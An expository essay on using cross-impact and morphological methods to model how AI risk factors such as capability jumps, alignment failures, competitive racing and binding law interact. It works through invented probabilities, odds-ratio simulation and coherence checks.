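# Modeling interactions between AI risk factors with cross-impact and morphological methods

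## The problem of linked AI risk factors, and the terms needed

Cross-impact and morphological methods are structured ways to reason about several uncertain developments at once. In cross-impact methods, experts estimate how one event would change the probability of others. Morphological methods identify which combinations of conditions can exist together. Both suit problems with little past data, where analysts must rely heavily on expert judgement. Risk from advanced AI is one such problem. Its risk factors, the conditions or events that raise or lower the chance of serious harm from AI, are hard to analyze separately. For example, a sudden rise in AI capabilities could make accidents more likely and push rival companies to hurry.

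A link between two risk factors can change the chance that both occur, even if the overall chance of each stays the same. Suppose that over five years the chance of a sudden jump in AI capability is 30%, and the chance of a serious failure in which an AI system pursues something nobody intended is 10%. (These numbers, like all those in the example below, are invented.) If the two events are independent, the chance of both is 0.30 × 0.10, or 3%. Now suppose that a jump would raise the chance of a failure to 25%, while the overall chance of a failure is still 10%. The chance of both becomes 0.30 × 0.25, or 7.5%, two and a half times as high. With only the two original estimates, the chance of both could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

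Multiplying the separate chances of two events means assuming that they are independent, so that one event happening doesn't change the probability of the other. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report that most current AI risk models are built on the assumption that their parameters, the numbers used as inputs, are independent. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, and they give no count of published models to support this observation about the field. They consider the assumption rarely justified, because the capabilities of AI systems tend to rise together. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software evade detection. An analyst who treats these two steps of an attack as independent will therefore tend to underestimate the chance that both succeed.

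Modelers often leave out links between risk factors, largely because including them takes so much work. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be linked, so five parameters give ten pairs and ten give forty-five. The modeler must also assign a number to each link added, and Jackson and colleagues point out that this number may be so uncertain that it defeats the purpose of adding the link. They take this as a reason to keep models small.

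The cyberattack model in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) illustrates the compromise. It represents some dependence by joining the steps of an attack in a network. The method also allows for a shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, that affects several steps at once, and for copulas, which are mathematical functions that link separate probabilities without changing any of them. The cyberattack model omits both for simplicity.

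### Four factors for a worked example

A small example makes the methods easier to compare. Each of its four factors is an event that an observer could confirm or rule out for the period from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2031. The probabilities are invented and are not forecasts.

| Factor | What would count as its occurrence | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|
| Capability jump (J) | An independent evaluator's index of AI ability, chosen in advance, rises as much within six months as it rose in the two years before | 30% |
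| Serious alignment failure (F) | An AI system pursues something its developers or users did not intend, and an official inquiry finds that this caused more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | 10% |
| Intensified racing (R) | At least two of the five largest AI developers release a model after skipping or shortening a safety test that their own published policies require, and their statements or documents give competition as a reason | 40% |
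| Binding law (L) | A new federal statute takes effect in the United States that lets a public authority stop the training or release of an AI model on safety grounds | 20% |

The definitions are deliberately narrow because two experts who give different probabilities for "a dangerous AI accident" may have different accidents in mind. Jackson and colleagues see a similar weakness in AI companies' published safety frameworks, where phrases such as "meaningful uplift" name a real concern but are too vague to enforce consistently. The damage threshold for an alignment failure follows California's Senate Bill 53, which concerns risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The bill would not itself count as a binding law in the example, because it is a state measure that obliges developers to assess risks and publish protocols.

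Narrow definitions also leave out relevant cases. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) describes the danger of racing as competition that leads companies to cut corners on safety. Defining the racing factor by skipped tests captures one visible sign of this, but would miss a race whose only sign was thinner staffing of safety teams. Similarly, the law factor covers only one kind of policy response and leaves out international agreements and companies' own commitments.

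The choice of factors matters even more than their wording. Gordon, who devised the first cross-impact method with Olaf Helmer in 1966, warns in *Cross-Impact Method* (1994) that any influence missing from the initial set of events is missing from the whole study. Most of the studies he describes have between 10 and 40 events. The example here has only four, and it omits criminal misuse of AI, the supply of chips and war.

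Even with only four factors, the chance that all four events occur depends heavily on how they are linked. If they are independent, it is 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.20, or 0.24%. With strong enough links, it could be as high as 10%, the probability of the rarest event. Links can also lower a joint probability. If racing and a binding law were independent, the chance of both would be 8%, but if a law cut the chance of racing from 40% to 15%, it would be only 3%.

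### Probability terms

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has occurred. For example, P(F|J) = 0.25 means that the chance of a serious alignment failure is 25% if a capability jump occurs. This differs from P(J|F), the chance of a jump given a failure, which is the chance of both divided by the chance of a failure, or 0.075/0.10 = 75%. Someone who learned in 2032 only that a serious failure had happened should raise the probability of a jump from 30% to 75%.

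Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021), in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, stress that events can be probabilistically dependent without any causal relationship between them, so dependence alone does not show that failures cause jumps. They measure dependence by dividing the probability of both events occurring by the product of their separate probabilities. A result of 1 means independence. For the jump and the failure, the result is 0.075/0.03, or 2.5, whichever event comes first in the question.

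The link between risks is often a shared cause. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes many firms that rely on the same outside supplier's AI model. The firms don't harm one another, but when the model fails, they all have grounds to claim on the same day. Insurance depends on mostly independent losses, and a premium large enough to cover these simultaneous losses would be more than any customer would plausibly pay.

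A joint distribution gives a probability for every possible combination of outcomes, and these probabilities add up to 1. For the jump and the failure there are four combinations:

| | Alignment failure | No alignment failure |
|---|---|---|
| Capability jump | 7.5% | 22.5% |
| No capability jump | 2.5% | 67.5% |

Every other quantity can be calculated from such a table. The first column adds up to 10%, the overall chance of a failure, and the chance of a failure if there is no jump is 2.5/70, or about 3.6%.

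A configuration, or scenario, fixes one state for every factor, and the number of configurations grows quickly as factors are added. Four yes-or-no factors have 16, and Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, calculate that 11 factors with three outcomes each have 177,147. No expert can give a considered probability for each of that many, so in cross-impact and morphological methods experts judge factors in pairs instead. These pairwise judgments do not fully determine the joint distribution. For four yes-or-no factors, the joint distribution contains 15 numbers that can vary freely, while the four separate probabilities and one number for each of the six pairs supply only ten. The other five have to come from further questions or from assumptions built into the method.

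The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, and 25% to odds of 1 to 3. The odds ratio is the factor by which one event multiplies another's odds. In the example, a capability jump has an odds ratio of 3 on alignment failure. Gordon uses odds ratios to describe how events affect one another. A practical advantage is that multiplying odds never pushes a probability above 100%. Tripling the 40% probability of racing would give an impossible 120%, while tripling its odds, from 0.67 to 2, gives a probability of 67%.

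Gordon's odds ratio compares the odds after an event with the initial odds, whereas statisticians usually compare the odds after an event with the odds when it does not occur. The statisticians' ratio for the same table would be 9.

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical or graded judgements from experts. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers as a group and revise them, and the organizers combine the revised figures. Each answer includes a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. For the alignment failure in the example, an expert might give a best guess of 10%, a range of 3% to 25%, and 80% confidence in that range.

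The experts' workload grows quickly. One ransomware model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) has ten risk factors. Each expert estimates every factor at five levels of AI capability, giving a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with rare expertise.

AI companies have already sought judgements about links of this kind. Koessler and Schuett report that OpenAI consulted professional forecasters before it released GPT-4, and that the forecasters expected a delayed launch to reduce competitive dynamics. Cross-impact analysis uses judgements like this, about how one event would change another, as its inputs.

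### What each method asks and returns

In the original, probabilistic form of cross-impact analysis, experts give each event an initial probability and then answer Gordon's question for each pair: "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" They judge the effect of a jump on racing separately from the effect of racing on a jump, so n events require n² − n answers, or 12 for the four factors and 1,560 for a study with 40 events. A computer simulation uses the answers to calculate a new probability for each event. Analysts can then change one input, for example by making a law more likely, and see how the other probabilities change.

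Morphological analysis does not use probabilities. Analysts list several possible states for each factor, and experts judge whether each pair of states can coexist. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, notes that these judgements involve neither direction nor causality, so one answer per pair is enough. Four factors with four states each give 96 pairs of states to check and 256 configurations, according to the counts in Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*. The method returns the configurations that contain no impossible pair, but does not rank them by likelihood.

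Cross-impact balances, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed in 2001, keep the direction of influence but drop the probabilities. Experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or restricts each state of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. For each state in a scenario, *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) adds up the scores it receives from the other states, and keeps the scenarios in which no factor has an alternative state with a higher total. An analyst can also start from any scenario and repeatedly move its factors to states with higher totals. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), which applies the method, describes how this process settles on either one fixed scenario or a small cycle of scenarios.

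### Three meanings of "consistent"

Writers on all of these methods use the word "consistent" to mean different things. Gordon applies both "coherent" and "consistency" to probabilities that can all hold at once, and Koessler and Schuett write of checking the "consistency" of experts' estimates. Ritchey uses "internal consistency" for conditions that can coexist, while Weimer-Jehle has a "principle of consistency" for scenarios whose states support one another. Salo and colleagues use the word within one paper for outcomes that are likely to occur together, for Weimer-Jehle's rule, and for statements that some joint distribution can satisfy. Using three separate words avoids this confusion.

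A set of stated probabilities is *coherent* if at least one joint distribution can satisfy all of them. Suppose an expert puts the probability of a capability jump at 30%, an alignment failure at 10%, and a failure given a jump at 50%. The probability of both would then be 15%, which is more than the 10% given for a failure, so the three estimates are incoherent and at least one has to change. Coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong about the world.

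Two conditions are *compatible* if they can exist together. A fully enforced worldwide ban on releasing new AI models is incompatible with a new release every month. A capability jump and a binding law are compatible, even if an expert thinks the combination is very unlikely.

A scenario is *self-consistent* if each state in it is the one that the others favor most, with ties allowed. Suppose a scenario includes a jump, racing and a binding law, but no alignment failure. Experts score the effect on racing as +2 for the jump, −3 for the law and zero for the absence of failure, with the opposite scores for the absence of racing. Racing then totals −1 and its absence +1, so the scenario is not self-consistent. Its conditions are still compatible, since companies can cut corners while a law against it is in force, and a coherent set of probabilities could give the scenario a chance of 1% or more.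 Discarding it as "inconsistent" would therefore exclude a possible future from the analysis.

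## The cross-impact matrix: how stated probabilities become simulated futures

Cross-impact analysis began in 1966, when Gordon and Helmer asked whether forecasters could base forecasts on how they thought future events might interact. In the Delphi method, an older way of pooling forecasts, experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. This can give a probability for each event, but it doesn't analyze how the events affect one another. That gap helped motivate the first cross-impact techniques, according to *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis* (Panula-Ontto, 2016).

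Gordon and Helmer first applied the idea in a card game called Future. Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away thousands of copies as a promotion. Each card described a future event and gave its probability, based largely on the two designers' judgement. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read its effects, which might raise the probability of event 12 by 10 percent and lower that of event 53 by 15 percent. The game ended with one stack of events that had happened and another of events that had not. Players could also "invest" in an event they wanted, though sometimes it was best to invest in a different event that would make the desired one more likely.

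### The first computer version

Gordon and Hayward programmed the cross-impact approach at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1968. Their program decided the events one at a time, adjusted the probabilities of the remaining events whenever one occurred, and then repeated the whole process. After many runs, the share of runs in which an event had occurred became its new probability. According to Gordon, the program took each event's effect on another as a number from −10 to +10.

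Schindler (1979), in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, sets out the rule that the program used to adjust probabilities. It needs three facts about each effect: its mode (whether one event makes the other more or less likely), its strength, and the time it has to work. Gordon and Hayward estimated these themselves in their demonstrations, and suggested that later users gather estimates through a consensus-building technique such as Delphi. In a slightly rearranged form, the rule is:

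P′ = P + M × S × ((T − d)/T) × P(1 − P)

P is the affected event's probability beforehand and P′ its probability afterwards. M is +1 for an effect that raises the probability and −1 for one that lowers it. S is the strength, from 0 to 1. T is the length of the forecast period, and d is the time that passes before the first event happens. (Schindler prints the signs the other way round, which would make a helpful event lower the probability.)

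Suppose racing has a probability of 40% over five years, and a capability jump promotes it with strength 0.5. A jump after one year would add 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.24, or about 10 percentage points, to the probability of racing. A jump after four years would add only about 2 points, because little time would be left for it to act.

The factor P(1 − P) keeps the result between 0 and 1, but it also limits how far a probability can move. Selwyn Enzer, who developed later versions of the method, objected that the formula could never raise the probability of an unlikely event by a large amount. An alignment failure with a probability of 10% could rise to 19% at most, so the rule cannot represent the jump to 25% in the earlier example. Gordon and Hayward had picked the formula for convenience and intuitive appeal, and invited others to try different ones.

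They also assumed that when an event does not occur, the probabilities of other events stay the same. If five years pass without a capability jump, the program does not change the probability of an alignment failure, even if the person who estimated it had allowed for the chance of a jump. The two developers considered this an oversimplification that later versions could easily correct, and Enzer corrected it when he replaced the formula with changes in odds.

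### The odds-ratio procedure

Gordon's 1994 account describes the version that became normal practice. It works as follows:

1. Analysts choose a set of events.
2. Experts give each event an initial probability.
3. For every ordered pair, experts say what the probability of one event would become if the other occurred. Analysts convert each answer into an odds ratio, and calculate a second ratio for the case in which the other event does not occur.
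4. The computer picks an event at random.
5. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the event's current probability, the event occurs.
6. It multiplies the odds of the undecided events by the ratios for what has just happened.
7. It repeats steps 4 to 6 until it has decided every event. This completes one play, which produces one scenario.
8. It restores the initial probabilities and runs many more plays. The share of plays in which an event occurs is that event's final probability.

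Gordon's formula for step 6 multiplies the *initial* odds each time, which, taken literally, would erase the effect of every earlier event in the play. The program has to multiply the current odds for effects to build up.

The wording of the events in step 1 affects everything that follows. Schindler passes on rules from other developers of the method that each event should be single and specific, and that its description should include a cause only if the cause is part of what the analysts want to study. The racing factor in the example relies on that exception, since a skipped safety test counts as racing only if developers give competition as a reason. Enzer adds that analysts should leave out events that are almost certain to happen or almost certain not to.

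Experts who find conditional probabilities hard to state can score each effect instead. *Cross-impact analysis experimentation using two techniques to revise marginal probabilities* (Mphahlele, Olugbara and colleagues, 2011) converts such scores into odds ratios. On a scale from −3 to +3 with a maximum ratio of 10, a score of +1 multiplies the odds by 4, +2 by 7 and +3 by 10, while negative scores divide the odds by the same amounts. The analyst chooses the maximum ratio. A score of +1 raises a probability of 25% to 57% if the maximum is 10, but only to 40% if it is 4.

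Running more plays reduces the random error in the results. Gordon and Hayward ran 1,000 plays, and Mphahlele and colleagues ran 500. Schindler cites a finding that average probabilities settle after about 50 plays. But for an event with a true probability of 25%, the typical random error after 50 plays is about 6 percentage points, which is larger than many of the effects analysts look for. After 1,000 plays, it is about 1.4 points. *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis* (Jackson and Lawton, 1976) offers a way to avoid random draws by using mathematical bounds on the chance that several events all occur or all fail to occur.

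### One play by hand

Three of the four factors are enough to show how a play works. The probabilities are again invented, and are higher than the earlier ones to make the effects easier to see. A capability jump starts with a probability of 0.40, a serious alignment failure with 0.30 and a binding law with 0.25. If a jump occurs, the probability of a failure rises to 0.45 and that of a law to 0.30. If a failure occurs, the probability of a law rises to 0.55.

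Suppose the computer picks the jump first and draws 0.22. This is below 0.40, so the jump occurs. The probability of a failure then rises to 0.45, and the probability of a law rises to 0.30. The law's odds go from 0.333 to 0.429, an odds ratio of 1.29.

The computer picks the failure next and draws 0.31, so the failure occurs too. Without the jump, it would not have occurred, because 0.31 is above the initial probability of 0.30.

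The last event to be decided is the law. If an expert puts the probability of a law at 0.25, and at 0.55 after a failure, then a failure raises the odds from 0.333 to 1.222, an odds ratio of 3.67. The program multiplies the current odds of 0.429 by this ratio to get 1.57, which is a probability of 0.61. If the next draw is 0.58, the law takes effect, and the play ends with a scenario in which all three events have happened.

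The program calculated the figure of 0.61 by assuming that the effects of a jump and a failure multiply. The experts said how each one alone would change the chance of a law, but nobody asked them about the two together.

This assumption could be wrong in either direction. Legislators might respond to a disaster the same way whether or not a sudden advance came first, which would leave the probability at 0.55. The two together might cause much more alarm than either alone. Or the advance might make legislators afraid of falling behind other countries, which would weaken their response to the disaster. If the experts' figures are ordinary conditional probabilities, they allow the probability of a law after both events to be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.67. Norman Dalkey, another early contributor to the method, saw the same difficulty in the 1968 version. In a passage that Schindler quotes, Dalkey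 concluded that computing scenarios would require either estimates of these higher-order interactions or a "more logically correct assumption" about them.

### Two meanings of an initial probability

An expert who puts the chance of a binding law at 25% could mean a *stand-alone* probability, which assumes that none of the other events occurs, or an *overall* probability, which accounts for how likely those events are and how they would affect the chance of a law. Gordon describes both and calls the overall version more elegant.

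The difference between stand-alone and overall probabilities affects what the simulation should do when an event does not occur. A stand-alone probability already assumes that the other events are absent, so their absence should leave it unchanged. An overall probability should usually fall when an event that would have raised it does not occur. Suppose a law has a 25% overall probability of passing, which rises to 55% after a failure that is 30% likely. Its probability without a failure must then be (0.25 − 0.30 × 0.55)/0.70, or about 12%. Gordon derives all the non-occurrence ratios this way, although the equation holds only for overall probabilities.

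Three events produce few enough outcomes to calculate the results exactly, without random draws. The table takes the events in the order jump, failure, law.

| What happens before the law | Chance (stand-alone) | Chance of a law (stand-alone) | Chance (overall) | Chance of a law (overall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump and failure | 18% | 61% | 18% | 61% |
| Jump only | 22% | 30% | 22% | 15% |
| Failure only | 18% | 55% | 12% | 50% |
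| Neither | 42% | 25% | 48% | 10% |
| **All cases together** | | **38%** | | **25%** |

If the experts gave stand-alone probabilities, the simulation produces a new forecast. The chance of a law rises from 25% to 38%, and the chance of a failure rises from 30% to 36%. Part of the increase for the law is indirect, because a jump makes a failure more likely, which in turn makes a law more likely. Panula-Ontto regards these indirect effects as the interesting part of the analysis, because the experts have already supplied the direct ones. In a large matrix, a long chain of effects can connect two events that seem unrelated.

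If the experts gave overall probabilities, the simulation should roughly reproduce them, as it does here. Gordon attributes any remaining differences to inconsistent judgements and to the missing higher-order combinations. In that case, analysts can use the simulation to see how changing one judgement affects the other probabilities, but it adds no new forecast.

Even when the totals match, the simulation can alter the relationships that the experts described. In the overall version of the example, a law takes effect in 36% of the plays with a jump, although the experts said 30%. The difference comes from double counting. The experts' overall figure already includes the chance that a jump leads to a failure and the failure leads to a law, but the program treats the 30% as a direct effect and adds the effect of the failure on top. If jumps affected the chance of a law *only* by causing failures,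 the figure would be about 31%. Mitchell and Tydeman, who devised a rival technique, made a related criticism of the 1968 program. According to Schindler, they faulted it for having no mechanism to keep the pairwise relationships intact.

Experts probably give something in between. Schindler thinks they consider the other events when they estimate initial probabilities, but "only incompletely and not systematically". If so, neither version of the calculation fits their answers exactly. Analysts can reduce the problem by telling experts which kind of probability to give and by asking separately for the direct effect of one event on another with everything else held fixed.

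### Sensitivity tests and policy tests

Analysts learn most from a completed matrix by changing it and comparing the results with those of an initial *calibration run*, which uses the experts' original judgements.

In a sensitivity test, analysts change one doubtful judgement and run the matrix again to see how much that judgement affects the results. If the results change a lot, the experts should spend more time on it.

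In a policy test, analysts change the matrix to reflect the immediate effects of an action. They can raise or lower an initial probability, add an event, or change the effect of one event on another. Suppose a new safety standard cut the stand-alone probability of an alignment failure in the invented example from 30% to 15%. The final probability of a failure would fall from 36% to 19%. The probability of a binding law would also fall, from 38% to 33%, because there would be fewer failures to provoke one.

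Gordon illustrates such tests with five possible developments in the chemical industry. One is that demands for consumer protection and pollution control lead the government to intervene more in innovation, which has an initial probability of 20%. Gordon then sets this probability to 100% and runs the matrix again.

| Event | Initial probability | Experts' answer if government intervenes | Result of the simulation |
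|---|---|---|---|
| Use of plastics in vehicles and construction grows sixfold | 15% | 10% | 13% |
| Computer calculations replace much chemical research | 25% | 35% | 30% |
| Chemical industry expands into textiles | 10% | 7% | 9% |
| Returns on conventional research decline | 20% | 40% | 29% |

Gordon concludes that the main consequence of intervention would be a rise in the probability of declining returns, from 20% to 29%. But the experts' answer in the matrix was 40%. All four simulated results lie about halfway between the initial probability and the experts' answer. The same happens in Gordon's other test, which makes computer-based research certain. According to the matrix, the probability of declining returns should then drop from 20% to 5%, but the simulation gives 13%.

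Random order is the likely explanation. When the computer picks events at random, it decides each of the other events before government intervention in half of the plays. In those plays the intervention comes too late to affect that event, so its average effect is only about half of what the experts stated. Random order can make sense in a calibration run, where nobody knows which event will come first. In a test of what happens if the government intervenes, the program should decide the intervention first. Gordon and Hayward's 1968 program already had a partial remedy. Users could mark some events as necessary predecessors of others, and the program decided the predecessors first.

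The same effect appears in the AI example. With stand-alone probabilities and the fixed order of jump, failure and law, the final chance of a law is 38%. With random order it is 31%, assuming that laws do not affect jumps or failures and that failures do not affect jumps. Two analysts could therefore use the same expert judgements and report different forecasts because their programs processed the events in different orders.

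The ranking of events by expected impact can also depend on the calculation technique. Mphahlele and colleagues found this by applying two techniques to one matrix of three events and another of ten. One was random simulation. The other, by Murray Turoff, repeatedly takes the event whose probability is closest to 0 or 1, treats it as settled and recalculates the others. The random simulation stayed closer to the views of the people who supplied the judgements, but this is not evidence that it forecasts better.

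Some comparisons need no simulation. Enzer added up the sizes of the effects in each row of the matrix, ignoring plus and minus signs, to find the events that influence others most. Enzer then added up each column, keeping the signs, to find the events that others influence most. An important event that responds little to the others would need direct action, while one that responds strongly might be easier to change indirectly. Enzer also recorded how widely the experts disagreed about each effect.

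### The burden of judgements

A matrix of 10 events requires 90 conditional probabilities. A matrix of 40 events requires 1,560, which would take an expert 26 hours at one minute per answer. Gordon calls the task fatiguing and tedious, and warns that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high." Tired experts may also start to repeat a few convenient numbers, and running more simulations can't correct this.

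Asking about combinations would remove the need to assume that effects multiply, but analysts would have to collect many more answers. They would need another 360 for 10 events, and 29,640 for 40, to cover how every pair of events jointly affects each remaining event. Asking only about the few combinations that matter most is more realistic. In the AI example, one extra question about the chance of a law after both a jump and a failure would replace the calculated 61% with a judgement.

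This effort is worthwhile only if people judge conditional probabilities better than they judge the final probabilities directly. Gordon acknowledges that some applications of the method rely on this assumption, which he calls "unproved". But he thinks breaking the problem into parts usually teaches the participants something, particularly when a surprising result forces them to reconsider a judgement.

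Some risk factors, such as the computing power available for training AI models, are also poorly represented by events that either happen or don't. Julius Kane's KSIM, published in 1972, handles continuous variables by expressing each as a percentage of its maximum and using the cross-impacts to adjust all of them at every time step. It shows how quantities might rise and fall together over time but does not give the probability that an event will occur.

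## Coherence: when the stated probabilities cannot all be true

A cross-impact program can produce a final probability for every event even when the experts' answers contradict one another, and the results may look reasonable. Analysts therefore have to check separately whether the answers are coherent, meaning that at least one joint distribution can satisfy all of them.

### The limits on a conditional probability

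Suppose event A has a 50% chance of happening and event B has a 60% chance. In 100 imagined futures, A happens in 50 and B in 60. Those add up to 110, so the two events must happen together in at least 10 futures, and they can happen together in at most 50. A therefore happens in 10 to 50 of the 60 futures with B, so P(A|B) must lie between 17% and 83%. Gordon uses these numbers to show that an expert who gives 50% and 60% can't also say that B rules out A.

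The general limits follow from the fact that an overall probability is a weighted average:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A|B) + P(not B) × P(A|not B)

The expert has already given P(A) and P(B). The last term, P(A|not B), could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 gives the highest possible value of P(A|B), and setting it to 1 gives the lowest:

(P(A) + P(B) − 1)/P(B) ≤ P(A|B) ≤ P(A)/P(B)

If the lower limit is negative, the true limit is 0, and if the upper limit is above 1, the true limit is 1. Gordon's 1994 text misprints the lower limit with its inequality sign reversed, which turns it into a second upper limit. Its combined formula also has P(1/1) where it should have P(1/2), but its worked example uses the limits correctly.

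The upper limit matters most when a common event affects a rare one. If a capability jump has a 30% chance and an alignment failure 10%, the chance of a failure given a jump can't exceed 33%. An expert who believes that a jump would make a failure more likely than not has to raise their estimate of the overall chance of a failure or lower their estimate of the chance of a jump.

These limits apply only to overall probabilities, so an answer outside them may mean only that the expert estimated the event's probability in isolation. Gordon lets the participants decide which judgement to change, and considers what they learn from doing so one of the method's main benefits.

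### A stricter test of each pair

Experts give two answers for every pair of events, P(A|B) and P(B|A). Each of them implies a probability that both events occur, and the two results have to agree:

P(A|B) × P(B) = P(B|A) × P(A)

This equation is the basis of Bayes' rule, and answers can break it while staying within their limits. Gordon's own example does so. It is a table of four unnamed events with initial probabilities of 25%, 40%, 75% and 50%, which Gordon uses to show how probabilities convert to odds. All twelve conditional probabilities lie within their limits. But event 2 has a probability of 50% if event 1 occurs, which puts the chance of both at 0.50 × 0.25, or 12.5%. Event 1 has a probability of 60% if event 2 occurs, which puts the same chance at 0.60 × 0.40, or 24%. The other five pairs disagree too:

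| Events | Chance of both, if the lower-numbered event is the condition | Chance of both, if the higher-numbered event is the condition | Range the limits allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 12.5% | 24% | 0–25% |
| 1 and 3 | 21.3% | 11.3% | 0–25% |
| 1 and 4 | 10% | 12.5% | 0–25% |
| 2 and 3 | 24% | 37.5% | 15–40% |
| 2 and 4 | 22% | 35% | 0–40% |
| 3 and 4 | 45% | 27.5% | 25–50% |

Event 1 raises the probability of event 3 from 75% to 85%, but event 3 lowers the probability of event 1 from 25% to 15%. This is impossible with ordinary conditional probabilities, because if A makes B more likely, then B makes A more likely. Events 2 and 3 have the same conflict of direction, as do events 3 and 4, so these inconsistencies are not rounding errors.

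The equation also makes half the questions unnecessary, because once experts have filled in half the matrix, probability theory determines the other half. Jackson and Lawton pointed this out in their 1976 critique, according to Schindler. A study with 40 events would need 780 conditional probabilities instead of 1,560. Developers who ask for both probabilities for each pair must therefore believe that the two answers contain different information.

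### Evidence and cause

There is a serious argument that experts' answers need not obey the usual laws of probability. A cross-impact may describe a cause that acts over time, in which case the question "if A occurs, what is the probability of B?" means "if A occurs *first*". Murray Turoff, who published an alternative method in 1972, made this argument using a small example of two events tied to particular times. Mitchell and Tydeman report, in a passage that Schindler quotes, that participants in their studies were often confused by the question and often took it to mean that one event had already happened. They note that, on that reading, the two sides of the equation would match only by coincidence unless the events were independent.

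The running example shows how much the reading matters. The chance of an alignment failure is 30%, the chance of a binding law is 25%, and the chance of a law given a failure is 55%. Here is one set of 1,000 futures that fits these figures. (All the numbers are invented.)

| What happens | Number of futures |
|---|---|
| A failure, followed by a law | 150 |
| A law, followed by a failure | 15 |
| A failure but no law | 135 |
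| A law but no failure | 85 |
| Neither | 615 |

A law takes effect in 250 of these futures, and 165 of those also have a failure. Most of the laws are responses to failures, so someone who learned only that a law had taken effect should raise the probability of a failure from 30% to 66%. But in the 100 futures where the law comes first, a failure follows in only 15. This may be partly because the law prevents some failures, and partly because less time is left for one to happen.

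The question "If the law passes, what is the probability of a failure?" has two correct answers, depending on how an expert interprets it. The answer is 66% if the expert treats the law as evidence about whether a failure has already happened, and 15% if the expert considers only failures after the law passes.

Experts whose answers break Bayes' rule may therefore still be correct. In these futures, when a failure comes first, the chance that a law follows is 150/285, or 53%, and when a law comes first, the chance that a failure follows is 15%. Both probabilities are correct, even though together they fail the test badly.

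The argument doesn't make the calculations correct, though. Gordon's procedure uses the weighted average to work out what happens when an event does *not* occur, and the weighted average needs ordinary conditional probabilities. With the causal figure of 15%, the formula gives a 35% chance of a failure if there is no law. The correct figure in the table is 135/750, or 18%. An analyst who wants causal answers has to ask about non-occurrence separately instead of calculating it. Selwyn Enzer, who had brought the formula into cross-impact analysis, later concluded with Alter that conditional probabilities didn't apply directly to causal situations. They attributed the problem to the early methods, which described events with no real order in time.

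Mitchell and Tydeman drew a different lesson from Turoff, arguing that if people answer as though one event comes first, the question should specify that order. They ask for the probability of each event if the other happens first, and for its probability if the other does not happen. They also ask which event would come first if both happened, then calculate ordinary conditional probabilities from the answers.

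If the questions about non-occurrence prove too difficult, an approximation can replace them. Schindler puts its error at 10–20% for highly correlated events. In the 1,000 futures above, the approximation gives a 14.7% chance of both a failure and a law, instead of 16.5%. The chance of a failure given a law is then 59% instead of 66%.

Even after specifying the order, analysts must decide whether the matrix should show an effect of A on C when A affects C only through B. Hilborn (1974), in *A Formal Method for the Construction of Cross Impact Matrices*, reports general agreement that it should not, but found that people did not follow this rule when filling in their own matrices. The same person rarely produced the same matrix twice. One researcher, who had already built several simulation models of a ten-variable system, produced two very different matrices of it on the same day.

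Hilborn's paper suggests that some contradictions arise because an expert interprets the same question differently from one cell to the next. The evidence is weak, since the paper gives no count of such cases and deals with matrices of environmental systems rather than probabilities of events. Hilborn recommends sketching the equations of a simulation model first, then copying the direct relationships into the matrix.

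### What a simulation does with a contradiction

Suppose experts put the chance of a capability jump at 40% and the chance of an alignment failure at 30%. They think a jump would raise the chance of a failure to 45%, and that a failure would lower the chance of a jump to 30% because developers would become more cautious. The first of these conditional estimates implies an 18% chance of both events, and the second implies 9%.

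A program that picks events in random order uses each answer in half of its plays. The results below assume overall probabilities, with the effects of an event not occurring calculated from the weighted average.

| | Failure given a jump | Jump given a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' answers | 45% | 30% |
| Program always decides the jump first | 45% | 60% |
| Program always decides the failure first | 23% | 30% |
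| Program picks the order at random | 34% | 45% |

With random order, the results match neither answer. The experts said that a failure would make a jump less likely, but a jump is more common in plays with a failure (45%) than overall (40%). The calibration run does not reveal this, because the final probabilities are exactly 40% and 30%, as the experts said.

If the experts' answers were consistent, the order of these two events would make no difference. If the experts had given 60% for a jump after a failure, all three ways of running the program would have reproduced both answers. Running each pair of events in both orders is therefore a quick test for contradictions.

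With three or more events, the order in which the program processes them can matter even when the experts' answers are coherent. In the previous section, the chance of a law given a jump came out at 36% because the program processed the failure before the law. If it processes the law immediately after the jump, it reproduces the experts' 30%.

### When every pair passes and the whole still fails

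Suppose three AI developers are competing to be the first to release a certain kind of system, and a forecaster gives each a 50% chance. Only one can be first, so the probability that one wins given that another has won is zero. The limits allow zero here, and both sides of the Bayes equation are zero, so each pair of answers is coherent on its own. But the three probabilities add up to 150%, so no joint distribution can satisfy them all.

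Other cases are harder to spot. Suppose a jump, a failure and a law each have a 50% chance. Safety researchers say a failure would occur in 90% of futures with a jump. Policy specialists say a law would pass in 90% of futures with a failure, but in only 10% of futures with a jump. The estimates for each pair of events pass both tests.

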